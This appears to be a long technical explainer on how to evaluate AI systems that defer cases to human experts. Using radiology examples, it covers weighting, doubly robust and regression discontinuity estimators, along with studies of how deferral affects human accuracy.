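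The condition can fail if the vendor trained the software on the test films, because the software may then answer exactly the films whose diagnoses it has memorised. A hospital can avoid this by testing the software on its own patients' films.

It can also fail if the evaluator knows less about each case than the system did. If the log doesn't mark which of the 100 films were hard, the evaluator would have to treat the 60 films that Model A answered as typical of all 100, and would estimate the model's counterfactual score ψ as 58/60, or 0.97, when the true score is 0.90. Staff can cause the same problem by overriding the software, for example by sending the radiologist every film from a patient who looks very ill. Gao and Yin, in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, handle unrecorded factors like these by assuming a limit on how strongly they can affect who makes the decision.

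The other condition, positivity, requires every kind of case to have at least some minimum chance, ε, of being answered. Model A meets it with ε = 0.2, because it answers a randomly chosen fifth of the hard films. A system with a fixed threshold doesn't meet it, because it rejects every film above the threshold. The log would be the same whether the model was right on all of those films or none of them.

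Incomplete records can make positivity appear to hold when it doesn't. If a system rejects every blurred film and the evaluator records only the body part, the log will show some chest films answered and others rejected. But all the answered films are sharp, so they are a poor basis for estimating how the model would do on the rejected ones.

### Weighting the answered cases

Model A answers each hard film with a probability of 0.2, so each hard film it answers stands for 1/0.2 = 5 hard films. It answers every easy film, so each easy film stands only for itself. The weighted number of correct answers is 50 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 90, which gives ψ = 0.90. For Model B, it is 50 + 6 × 5 = 80, which gives 0.80. This method is called inverse probability weighting. If π(x) is the probability that the system rejects a case with input x, the estimate is the average over all cases of

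(1 − R) × S / (1 − π(x)).

The other scores can be calculated from ψ. Of Model A's estimated 90 correct answers, the hospital saw 58, which leaves 32 on the rejected films, so E[R × S] = 0.32. Subtracting this from the team score of 0.94 gives an expert-difference score θ^E of 0.62. The average effect on the deferred films, τ_ATD, is again 0.10. Someone with all the withheld diagnoses would get the same values.

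They match exactly only because Model A happened to read eight of the ten answered hard films correctly. If it had read nine correctly, the estimate for the 40 rejected films would be 36 correct readings, the same as the radiologist's, and deferral would appear to gain nothing. If it had read seven correctly, τ_ATD would appear to be 0.20. The accuracy estimate for hard films has a standard error of about 0.13. Reducing that to 0.02 would take about 400 answered hard films, or about 4,000 films in all.

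The number of films answered also varies by chance. Suppose the system happened to answer 13 hard films instead of ten, and Model A read ten of them correctly. With a weight of five, those ten would count as 50, and ψ would be a perfect 1.00.

### The doubly robust estimator

Choe and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the weights with a prediction of the model's score. They use the answered cases to fit a function μ(x) that predicts S from the input. They then average μ(x) over all cases, answered or not, and call the result the plug-in estimate of ψ. If μ(x) is 1 for easy films and 0.8 for hard ones, the plug-in estimate for Model A is 0.90.

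The accuracy of the plug-in estimate depends on the accuracy of the prediction μ(x). If μ(x) were 0.9 for hard films, the estimate would be 0.95 instead of 0.90. The answered hard films reveal this error, because S − μ(x) is 0.1 on each of the eight correct readings and −0.9 on each of the two wrong ones, for a total of −1. Each of these films represents five hard films, so the total for all hard films is −5. Dividing by all 100 films gives a correction of −0.05, which brings the estimate back to 0.90.

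The full estimate is the average over all cases of

m = μ(x) + (1 − R) × (S − μ(x)) / (1 − π(x)).

For a rejected case, the estimate uses only the prediction. In the example with 13 answered hard films, a prediction of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.88, compared with 1.00 from weighting alone.

An outside evaluator usually has to estimate π(x) as well. Suppose the evaluator wrongly thinks Model A answers half the hard films and so gives each answered one a weight of two. Weighting alone would then give ψ = 0.66. The table shows the combined estimate with correct and incorrect inputs.

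| Predicted accuracy on hard films | Correct weight of 5 | Incorrect weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 (incorrect) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. With correct predictions, the errors on the answered films average zero, so the weights don't matter. With correct weights, the correction removes the whole error in the predictions. A weight of two instead of five removes only two fifths of that error, so three fifths of the original 0.05 remains, or 0.03. The bias is therefore the error in the predictions multiplied by the relative error in the weights. If π̂ and μ̂ are the estimated functions and π and μ the true ones, it is the average of

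(π̂ − π) × (μ − μ̂) / (1 − π̂).

For hard films, this is (−0.3) × (−0.1) / 0.5 = 0.06, and half the films are hard.

Neither function has to be very accurate, because the product of two small errors is much smaller than either one. Choe and colleagues' confidence intervals are reliable in large samples if this product shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. At 10,000 cases, 1/√n is 0.01, so errors of somewhat less than 0.1 each could be small enough. Dividing by 1 − π̂ increases the bias when the system hardly ever answers a certain kind of case.

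The evaluator also must not check predictions on the films used to fit them. A flexible prediction method can memorise those scores, which makes S − μ(x) close to zero and removes the correction when it is most needed. Choe and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They split the cases into several parts, or folds, fit both functions on all but one fold, and calculate m on the fold they left out. They repeat this until every case has a value of m, then average the values. The standard error is the standard deviation of m divided by √n.

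This standard error assumes that the evaluator chose the number of cases in advance. A hospital that recalculates the interval every week and stops when the result looks clear will be wrong more often than the interval implies. Choe and colleagues provide a wider interval that remains valid in large samples no matter how often the hospital recalculates it.

### A formula for the expert-difference score

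Choe and colleagues point out that their method can also estimate θ^E. We can write this as a formula for each case. The score is the average of (1 − R) × S + R × E − R × S, and only the last term is unknown. Since R × S equals S − (1 − R) × S, we can replace it and get

θ^E = average of [2(1 − R) × S + R × E] − ψ.

For Model A, this is 2 × 0.58 + 0.36 − 0.90 = 0.62. Replacing ψ with its estimate gives each case the value

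2(1 − R) × S + R × E − m.

On a rejected film, this is the radiologist's score minus the model's predicted score, E − μ(x). If the model's predicted score is 0.8 on each hard film, the 40 rejected films add 36 − 32 = 4. The ten answered hard films add 8 and the easy films add 50, for a total of 62.

Working case by case also gives the right standard error. The same answered films affect both the observed part of the formula and the estimate of ψ, so an evaluator can't calculate the two uncertainties separately and combine them as if they were independent. Removing the 2 from the formula gives an estimate of the total gain from deferral instead.

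### Tests with known answers

Choe and colleagues tested the method on the two simulated classifiers described earlier, whose counterfactual scores are 0.86 and 0.74. Each classifier rejected points near its own boundary with probability 0.8 and other points with probability 0.2. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated 2,000 points and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference in ψ. If the method is reliable, the interval should miss the true difference in about 5% of runs.

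The table gives the share of intervals that missed the true value, with the average interval width in brackets. Each row is for a different method of fitting the functions. The "super learner" combines several prediction methods, including random forests.

| Fitting method | Plug-in | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
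| Super learner | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

With either flexible method, the doubly robust intervals missed the true value at the intended rate and were about half as wide as those from weighting alone. The plug-in intervals were very narrow but usually missed the true value. Linear models failed because they couldn't represent a system that rejects points in a band and answers on both sides of it. This made both estimated functions wrong, and double robustness doesn't protect against that.

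The researchers also varied ε from 0.5 to 0.1. The doubly robust intervals with flexible methods stayed reliable down to 0.2, but missed the true value too often below that. This limit would be different for other data. In the main test, the researchers also helped the method somewhat by capping the estimated rejection probabilities at the true maximum of 0.8, which an auditor would know only if the vendor disclosed it.

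They then used the Brier score to compare image classifiers on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 categories. They had access to the hidden predictions, so they could check each estimated difference in ψ.

| Systems compared | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, fixed confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two random rejection rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
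| Different final layers, same type of random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true difference, though the last barely does. The random rules rejected each image with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the classifier's confidence.

The fixed thresholds violated positivity, so the first result was partly luck. The system with the stricter threshold rejected every image the other did, plus some more. Choe and colleagues explain that the two sets of rejected images were similar and had similar average scores, 0.604 and 0.576. Errors in estimating the missing scores therefore probably largely cancelled when the researchers subtracted one system's ψ from the other's. They might not cancel when comparing two unrelated products, or when a hospital wants the ψ of a single model.

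A hospital assessing a vendor's software would also find it harder to fit μ and π. The researchers used image features from the same neural network that the classifiers used. The hospital would have to get features from somewhere else, and these might not capture what makes the software reject a film.

### Randomising the decision or only the disclosure

Most deferring systems use fixed thresholds, and a vendor could defeat this estimation by having its software never answer certain cases. Choe and colleagues therefore want regulators to require vendors to reveal some of the answers their systems withhold. The vendor and the evaluator would agree on what share to reveal, so the vendor wouldn't have to expose its whole model. The evaluator would still need to know which cases the system rejects, because predictions alone don't show how well the model does on them.

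Palomba and colleagues object that random rejection is "impractical/unethical" in deferring systems, which don't choose cases for experts at random. The objection is strong if the model's random answers determine what happens to patients. Model A reads eight of its ten answered hard films correctly, while a radiologist who is right 90% of the time would read nine correctly on average. The randomness therefore results in about one fewer correct diagnosis per hundred films with Model A, and three fewer with Model B.

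Random rejection may be acceptable when mistakes do little harm. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a consumer marketplace that chose 10% of its push notifications at random so that it could evaluate other ways of choosing them. Choe and colleagues also cite research in which random rejection makes a classifier more accurate on unfamiliar data or helps it meet a fairness requirement. But a hospital that only wants the best team score has little reason to randomise, since Okati and colleagues showed that a threshold rule is best.

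The hospital can also make this estimate without letting the model defer at random. In their main text, Choe and colleagues ask for a classifier with some chance of answering every case, which sounds like random deferral. In an appendix, however, they ask only that vendors reveal a share of the withheld answers to evaluators. The radiologist could read all 40 rejected films as usual, and the vendor could then disclose the software's diagnoses for a random quarter of them. If the software was right on eight of those ten films, each would stand for four rejected films, giving the same estimate of 32 correct readings out of 40.

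This method meets most of the ethical objection, and it has statistical advantages over random deferral. The evaluator sets the probability of disclosure and so doesn't have to estimate it. The method works even if the software rejects films by a fixed threshold. Because the radiologist has read the same ten films, the evaluator can also count how many the radiologist got right and the software got wrong, and vice versa. Under random deferral, the software answers some films in place of the radiologist, so nobody learns what the radiologist would have said about them.

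Hospitals already test software in a similar way. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent evaluation as testing a model in its intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, hid them from clinicians, and later compared them with what happened. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes chest X-ray software that ran in the British health service with its output hidden from radiologists. Because the test changed nobody's care, the hospitals could approve it as an evaluation of their service.

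Silent testing still takes work. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the United States usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the reviewers must decide whether the software counts as a medical device, which can bring further requirements. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of silent trials that found large differences in how people run them and a lack of clear guidelines. A hospital would also need a plan for cases where a disclosed diagnosis suggests the radiologist missed a tumour. The chest X-ray study anonymised its data, which would make it hard to call a patient back.

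The practical objection is harder to answer, because disclosure depends on the vendor. The evaluator has to choose the films at random, and the vendor has to record its answers before learning which ones it must reveal. Otherwise the vendor could disclose only the answers that make its software look good. If a regulator can force a vendor to reveal a quarter of the withheld answers on a test set, it could probably force disclosure of all of them. That would remove the need for estimation, and a few thousand more predictions would seldom reveal much about how the software works.

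In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) met the same two conditions without randomising any real decisions. They studied when to show people extra information, such as a model's prediction, before they make a judgement. For each case, they collected answers from at least two people, one who saw the information and one who didn't. This gives an average effect for the group, provided that the people who saw the information are comparable to those who didn't. A hospital could similarly have both the software and its radiologists read a set of old films, but only if the vendor lets the software answer on every film. If the vendor refuses and the software uses a fixed threshold, the hospital can compare the two only on films close to that threshold.

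## Estimating the model's missing answers when a fixed threshold decides

When a system defers by a fixed threshold, weighting the answered cases can't help estimate the model's missing answers, because every deferred case has a higher reject score than any answered case. A hospital with only its own log can still work out the range each performance score must lie in, and estimate the radiologist's advantage over the model on films at the threshold.

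### What the log can rule out

Suppose Model A had used a fixed threshold and had still been right on 58 of the 60 films it answered, with the radiologist right on 36 of the 40 it deferred. Each true score would then lie between the two columns below.

| | If the model was wrong on all 40 | If the model was right on all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual score (ψ) | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Expert-difference score (θ^E) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
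| Total gain from deferral | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Average effect on the deferred (τ_ATD) | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The first three ranges are each 0.40 wide, equal to the rejection rate, because every deferred film adds one unknown answer. Collecting more films doesn't narrow the ranges. With the Brier score, which runs from −1 to 1, they would be twice as wide.

The hospital can't tell whether deferral helps. It could rule out a loss only if the radiologist had read every deferred film correctly. It also can't tell whether the gain is larger with Model A or Model B, because the range for the total gain depends only on the radiologist's readings and is the same for both.

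### Comparing films on either side of the threshold

Palomba and colleagues learn more by using the reject scores. If the threshold is 0.60, the software reads a film that scores 0.599 and the radiologist reads one that scores 0.601. The two films should be about equally hard, so a jump in accuracy at 0.60 is probably due to the change of reader.

This method is a regression discontinuity design, which researchers first used in 1960 to study how public recognition affects students' chances of a scholarship. Its estimand is

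τ_RD = E[E − S | K = κ],

where K is the reject score and κ is the threshold. It is the radiologist's average advantage on films exactly at the threshold, and it says nothing directly about films far above it.

The method assumes continuity. If we could plot the software's accuracy against the reject score for all films, answered or not, the curve must not jump at the threshold, and neither must the radiologist's. Each curve may slope as steeply as it likes. The hospital sees the software's curve only below the threshold and the radiologist's only above it, so it has to estimate where each one meets the threshold:

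1. Choose a window of reject scores around the threshold. A narrow window leaves few films, and a wide one brings in films that differ more from those at the threshold.
2. Give films closer to the threshold more weight.
3. Fit one line to the software's results below the threshold and another to the radiologist's results above it.
4. Extend both lines to the threshold and subtract the software's value from the radiologist's.

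Suppose the software's accuracy falls steadily from 0.92 at a reject score of 0.50 to 0.82 at the threshold of 0.60, and the radiologist's accuracy falls from 0.89 at the threshold to 0.84 at a score of 0.70. Accuracy then jumps by 0.89 − 0.82 = 0.07 at the threshold, in the radiologist's favour.

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) also describes a simpler method, which compares the average outcomes on the two sides of a small window. Here the averages over the whole window are 0.87 for the software and 0.865 for the radiologist, so this method would put the software slightly ahead. Unlike the lines, it doesn't adjust for the radiologist's films being harder.

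The hospital needs the reject scores for all this, or at least the films' order by score. A vendor that withholds diagnoses may not want to release those either.

If the radiologist's advantage never shrinks as the reject score rises, the jump also implies that the average advantage on deferred films is at least 0.07. With 40% of films deferred, this raises the lower bound on the total gain from −0.04 to 0.028. A good reject score should have this property, but we can't confirm from the log that a particular one does.

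### Whether to defer slightly more or slightly less

The jump is most useful for adjusting the threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold a little, some films that used to go to the software now go to the radiologist, and each adds τ_RD correct diagnoses on average. So for a small change,

change in team score = τ_RD × extra share of films deferred.

In the example, deferring another 100 films a year would add about seven correct diagnoses. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, prove more generally that treating slightly more cases is worthwhile exactly when the jump exceeds the cost of treating one. If deferring a film costs c, the hospital should lower the threshold when τ_RD is above c and raise it when τ_RD is below c.

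If deferral is free, the jump should therefore be zero at the best threshold, unless the best policy is to defer everything or nothing. If it weren't zero, the hospital could do better by raising or lowering the threshold. Palomba and colleagues give a similar explanation in an appendix. If the radiologist's time is limited, the jump can be positive even at the best threshold that limit allows.

A jump of zero doesn't prove that the threshold is good, because the jump would also be zero at the worst threshold if the reject score ranked films backwards. The slopes help distinguish the two cases. In the example, the software's accuracy falls faster than the radiologist's as the reject score rises, so the radiologist's advantage grows, as it should.

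The two lines were fitted only to films scoring 0.50 or above, so the score of 0.46 where they would cross may not be the best threshold. It would be safer to lower the threshold slightly and measure the jump again.

### When the radiologists were there first

In Palomba and colleagues' hospital example, doctors diagnosed every patient until the hospital introduced a system that gives some patients to a model. The managers want to know what the model has changed. The missing answers are now the doctors' diagnoses for the patients the model handled, and rerunning the model can't supply them.

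Given Model A's counts, the radiologist might have read anywhere from none to all of the 60 answered films correctly, so without the software the hospital would have scored between 0.36 and 0.96. Its team score is 0.94, so the software changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.58.

The jump can be used for this hospital too, with the sign reversed. If the radiologist is 0.07 better at the threshold, giving the software a film there loses 0.07 correct diagnoses on average, so the software should get slightly fewer films.

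That is still not the effect of introducing the system. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) shows how different the two can be, using a school experiment in Malawi in which some students could win a cash award by scoring in the top 15% on an exam. At the cut-off, receiving the award had a positive estimated effect on later test scores. But the estimated effect of having the cut-off, apart from who received the money, was negative and more than twice as large. Similarly, if doctors work differently on all their films once the software arrives, comparing films on either side of the threshold won't detect the change.

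### Results on synthetic and real data

Palomba and colleagues tested the method on the same seven systems and five data sets, at nine target coverages from 10% to 90%. They had both the model's and the expert's answers for every case but gave the regression only the answers a hospital would see.

We can therefore check their estimates against the team's accuracy. On the synthetic data, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.876 as coverage went from 10% to 30%. That change moved about a fifth of the cases from the expert to the model, so the expert's average advantage on those cases was about −0.068 / 0.2 = −0.34. The table compares averages calculated this way with the estimated jump in the middle of each range.

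| Target coverage | Estimated jump | Expert's average advantage on the surrounding fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.356 | −0.34 |
| 40% | −0.345 | −0.08 |
| 60% | 0.485 | 0.39 |

The estimates at 20% and 60% coverage have the right sign and are about the right size. A developer who followed them would defer less at 20% and more at 60%, moving toward the 40% coverage where accuracy peaks.

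The estimate at 40% coverage is much less accurate. At −0.345, it isn't close to zero, and its p-value of 0.052 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.69 to 0.00. Palomba and colleagues count it as agreeing with the theory because it doesn't differ significantly from zero, but the change of sign from 0.288 at 50% coverage is better evidence of agreement. The estimates in the middle may be imprecise because the reject scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, leaving fewer cases near these thresholds.

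On real data, most jumps were not statistically significant. The next table covers the most accurate system on each data set and uses the researchers' strict cut-off for significance.

| Data | Test cases (approximate) | Significant jumps, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10,000 | 7 |
| Photographs | 2,000 | 0 |
| Tweets | 5,000 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays | 880 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 2,000 | 5 |

The significant galaxy estimates were all negative, ranging from −0.153 to −0.228, at coverages from 20% to 60%. The model was better than a single annotator at those thresholds, so the system was deferring too much. For the tweets, the jump at 90% coverage was 0.348, so the system was deferring too little. Deferring 20% of the tweets instead of 10% raised the team's accuracy from 0.908 to 0.923.

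### Why the estimates are so imprecise

Palomba and colleagues blame small test sets and small differences between the model and the expert. A rough calculation for the X-rays shows how much the size of the test set matters. Suppose the window contains 100 films on each side of the threshold and both readers are right about 85% of the time. A plain average of 100 readings would have a standard error of about 0.036. The value at the end of a line fitted with equal weights would have a standard error about twice as large, 0.07, because a fitted line is least precise at its ends. The difference between two such values would have a standard error of about 0.10.

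The researchers count an estimate as significant only if it is at least about four standard errors from zero, which here means a jump of about 0.40. At 40% coverage, where the X-ray system was most accurate, the estimate was −0.069, with an implied interval of roughly −0.29 to 0.15. Because that interval includes zero, the hospital can't use it to decide which way to move the threshold. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would require about 2,500 films on each side of the threshold, or 25,000 in total if each side of the window holds a tenth of all films.

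The method is also least effective when a hospital most wants to use it. The jump is smaller when the threshold is better, so the hospital needs more films to tell whether to move the threshold.

The same loss of data occurs with hospital records. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied software that alerted staff when a patient's risk score reached 65. The software issued alerts rather than deferring cases, but the analysis is the same. Of 9,938 patients, only 963 had scores within seven points of the threshold. The alert lowered the rate of emergencies such as transfers to intensive care by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1).

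The result also depended on the width of the window. An automatic procedure had picked 6.09 points, but the researchers used seven because an outlier seemed to have influenced that choice. With windows wider than nine points, the interval included zero. A hospital should therefore report results for several windows.

### Checking the continuity assumption

Nobody can test continuity directly, because each reader's answers are missing on one side of the threshold. Palomba and colleagues recommend three indirect checks.

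One check is to count the cases just above and just below the threshold. A pile-up on one side suggests that somebody has manipulated the scores. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) gives the example of users who know how the software will score a comment and reword it until it falls below the threshold for removal. The study found no sign of this. Patients can't adjust the reject scores of their X-rays, but staff might retake a film to get the software to read it.

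The tweet data passed this check at every threshold. The galaxy data failed at most thresholds, though nobody had manipulated anything. The galaxies' reject scores were bunched around one value, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy. The X-ray data also failed at some thresholds, including those at 40% and 50% coverage, where the team was most accurate.

Another check is to look for jumps in things that deferral can't affect, such as the patient's age. Gallo and colleagues found no significant jump in age or in a measure of other illnesses. They also repeated the analysis on patients admitted before the alerts began and again found no significant jump.

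Palomba and colleagues used a simulated coin toss for this check. It can reveal when a regression finds jumps in pure noise, but because the toss is unrelated to the cases, it can't show whether the cases on either side of the threshold are alike. Real features of the patients or images would have been a better test.

The remaining check is to run the analysis at a false threshold. For example, there should be no jump at a reject score of 0.55, because the software answered the films on both sides of it. The researchers placed one false threshold below each real one and one above it. They found no significant jumps for the photographs, tweets or X-rays, but found some for the galaxies and, at high coverages, for the synthetic data.

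An estimate can fail a check and still be informative. The galaxy data did worst on the checks, but as coverage rose from 20% to 60%, the team's accuracy rose by 0.061, which implies an average expert advantage of about −0.15. The estimated jumps had the right sign but were somewhat too large.

An estimate that passes these checks can still be wrong. With few films in the window, the checks are as imprecise as the estimate and can easily miss a real problem. They also can't detect a change in how the radiologist works. If the radiologist read films more carefully because the software had deferred them, accuracy would jump at the threshold, but the number of films, the patients' ages and the results at false thresholds would not change.

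### Learning from several thresholds

If a system has used several thresholds, each gives its own estimate, which *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) calls a cutoff-specific effect. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate effects between the thresholds too. It studies a student loan programme in Colombia that required different exam scores in different regions, so students with the same score could qualify in one region but not another.

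Suppose two hospitals use the same X-ray software, which defers films scoring above a threshold to a radiologist. The threshold is 0.50 at the first hospital and 0.70 at the second, so a film that scores 0.60 goes to the radiologist at the first and to the software at the second. The two hospitals' patients may differ, so an evaluator first compares the software's accuracy at a score of 0.50, which both hospitals can measure from films scoring just below that. Suppose this accuracy is three percentage points higher at the second hospital.

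The method assumes that this three-point gap stays the same at higher scores. If the software is right on 83% of the second hospital's films at 0.60, it would have been right on 80% of the first hospital's films at that score. If the first hospital's radiologist is right on 88% of those films, the radiologist is eight points more accurate than the software would have been. The evaluator can repeat this for every score from 0.50 to 0.70.

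The evaluator can partly check the assumption by seeing whether the gap is constant below 0.50, where the software reads the films at both hospitals. But the gap might still change above 0.50, for example if one hospital's difficult films come mostly from an old scanner.

This also narrows the bounds. If 15 of the 40 films that the first hospital defers per hundred score between the two thresholds, only 25 answers remain unknown, and the width of the range for the total gain shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25. The model's answers for films that score above 0.70 remain unknown because neither hospital lets the software read them.

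### Deferral systems already in use

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use this design to compare an expert's accuracy with a model's at the threshold of a deferral system in use. The closest examples come from lending. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending* (2026) studied a bank in Peru that automatically offered loans to small businesses whose applicants scored above a threshold and sent the rest to loan officers. Women just below the threshold were less likely than men to take out loans and received smaller ones, but these gaps disappeared just above it. The study compared how the software and the loan officers treated women and men, but not how accurately they judged borrowers.

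Khoei (2025) came closer to measuring accuracy by using default rates on car loans. The study combined a regression discontinuity design with a comparison over time and found that automated lending decisions got substantially worse relative to human ones during the COVID-19 pandemic. An estimate of the expert's advantage can therefore go out of date even if the software stays the same.

Systems in use also tend to change. A hospital might adjust its threshold every week to keep the radiologist's workload steady, or the vendor might retrain the model on recent patients. One patient's result can then affect whether the system defers a later patient, which the standard method doesn't allow for. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by calculating the score each patient would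 have received under other versions of the system, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. In a simulated clinic that kept adjusting its threshold to refer 30% of patients, the method estimated an effect of 0.240 when the true effect was 0.247. The researchers have tested it only in simulations, and a hospital that bought its software would need the vendor to rescore its patients with each old version.

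## Whether experts answer deferred cases as they answered the test set

An evaluator who calculates the expert's score E from stored answers assumes that experts will do equally well once a system starts deferring cases to them. But most stored answers come from experts who saw an ordinary mix of cases and weren't told that software had deferred any of them. Deferral can change the mix of cases, what experts are told about them, and the experts' workload. A radiologist who read 36 of the 40 deferred films correctly for a test set might read 34 or 38 correctly in use.

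A small change matters because E − S is often a small difference between two large numbers. If the radiologist reads 34 films correctly, Model A's team score falls only from 0.94 to 0.92, but its average effect on the deferred films, τ_ATD, halves from 0.10 to 0.05. This error doesn't shrink as the test set grows, as random variation in a stable expert's answers would, because all the stored answers come from the same conditions. The deferral rule may also cause the change, since a hospital that moves its threshold changes how many films the radiologist reads and which kinds. E could therefore differ at every threshold. Palomba and colleagues assume that the result on one case doesn't depend on who handles the others, and they leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

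### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short message changes how well people do on deferred cases. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set these cameras off, so a model filters out the empty pictures and defers about 1% of all pictures to a person, who has to say whether each contains an animal. This is hard if the animal is distant or camouflaged.

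The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred pictures. For 20 of these, they told the participants nothing about the model. For the others, they told them that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. The table gives the participants' accuracy. We can work out the bottom row from the averages the researchers report.

| | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral mentioned |
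|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 57% | about 59% |

With the prediction hidden, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points.

The prediction did harm because it swayed people more when it was wrong. Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the prediction made people 5.1 points more accurate on pictures the model got right and 8.7 points less accurate on pictures it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain that people who saw no message already agreed with 70% of the model's right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, so the wrong predictions could change more people's answers.

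The size of this harm depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. They picked the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would neither help nor harm if the model were right on 63% of its deferred cases. The model was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 pictures it deferred, so the loss across them would have been less than one point.

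The choice of pictures also makes the people look more useful than they would be in practice. Without the prediction, they were about ten points more accurate than the model. But the pictures that were hard for the model were also hard for the people, and the full set contains fewer of those. Reweighting the results to match the full set shrinks the people's advantage to between two and four points. A one-line message that changes accuracy by 3.5 points could therefore matter as much as the choice between the model and a person.

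The message may work less well in a real system. The participants didn't know that the model had deferred all 80 pictures, so the message made some pictures stand out. An expert who receives only deferred cases would see the message with every case and might stop noticing it. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder after reading it, but they didn't measure how long people took. Two wildlife experts who completed the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral. The researchers still doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

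### Separating the message from the choice of cases

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no effect from telling people about deferral. Each of the 196 participants sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. A model had learned from stored human answers which pictures people were likely to get right, and it delegated those it predicted they would classify better than it could.

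One group knew the pictures they received had been delegated and was right 84.5% of the time. Another group received delegated pictures without being aware of it and was right 83.7% of the time. A control group sorted pictures drawn at random from the whole test set and was right 67.1% of the time. The model would have been right on 60% of the delegated pictures.

Most of the 17-point gap between the informed group and the control group probably comes from the choice of pictures rather than from people trying harder, because the uninformed group did nearly as well as the informed one. The message accounts for the 0.8-point difference between the informed and uninformed groups.

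This result is consistent with Bondi and colleagues' finding. If the groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the message runs from roughly −3 to 5 points, which includes the 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment. The messages also differed. Hemmer and colleagues told people once that the model would share out the work, and occasionally showed them a picture that the model had already labelled.

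Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gap between delegated and random pictures to confidence. People who received delegated pictures rated their own ability higher, and people with higher ratings were more accurate. But people also feel more able when the pictures are easier for them, so the ratings can't show whether confidence raised accuracy. A better test would compare the control and uninformed groups on only the pictures that the model would delegate, to see whether people do better when those pictures arrive together. The published accuracies imply that the model delegated about 17% of pictures, so each person in the control group saw about three of them.

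### A queue dominated by one kind of case

Pesenti and colleagues first showed that deferral can skew the mix of cases the expert sees. In their chest X-ray data, about 3% of the training films showed a collapsed lung. Three deferral methods, each with a target of deferring a tenth of the films, deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition were as common in the test films as in the training films, it would make up about 12% to 16% of the radiologist's queue, or four to five times its usual share.

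They then tested how this affects people, using galaxy images that a system had deferred. Each of 226 people classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. Depending on the group, 90%, 50% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth. Some of the figures marked "about" in the table come from combining the published averages.

| Smooth galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth ones | Accuracy on the others | Overall accuracy | "Smooth" answers given |
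|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% | about 57% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% | about 47% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% | about 40% |

People did worst on whichever kind of galaxy was common in their set. In the lopsided groups, the common kind made up nine tenths of the cases, so overall accuracy was nine or ten points lower.

The researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups (p = 0.74) despite the ten-point drop, probably because their test gave the two kinds of galaxy equal weight. Weighted that way, the groups scored about 74%, 75% and 72%. A team score weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, so it would reflect the whole drop.

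The last column suggests that people expected a more even mixture. If the group with 90% smooth galaxies had judged each image as the balanced group did, it would have answered "smooth" 67% of the time instead of 57%. The group with 10% would have answered "smooth" 27% of the time instead of 40%. In an exploratory analysis, Pesenti and colleagues found that people in the lopsided groups who switched after a long run of identical answers were more often wrong. They compare this to students who doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen "B" several times in a row.

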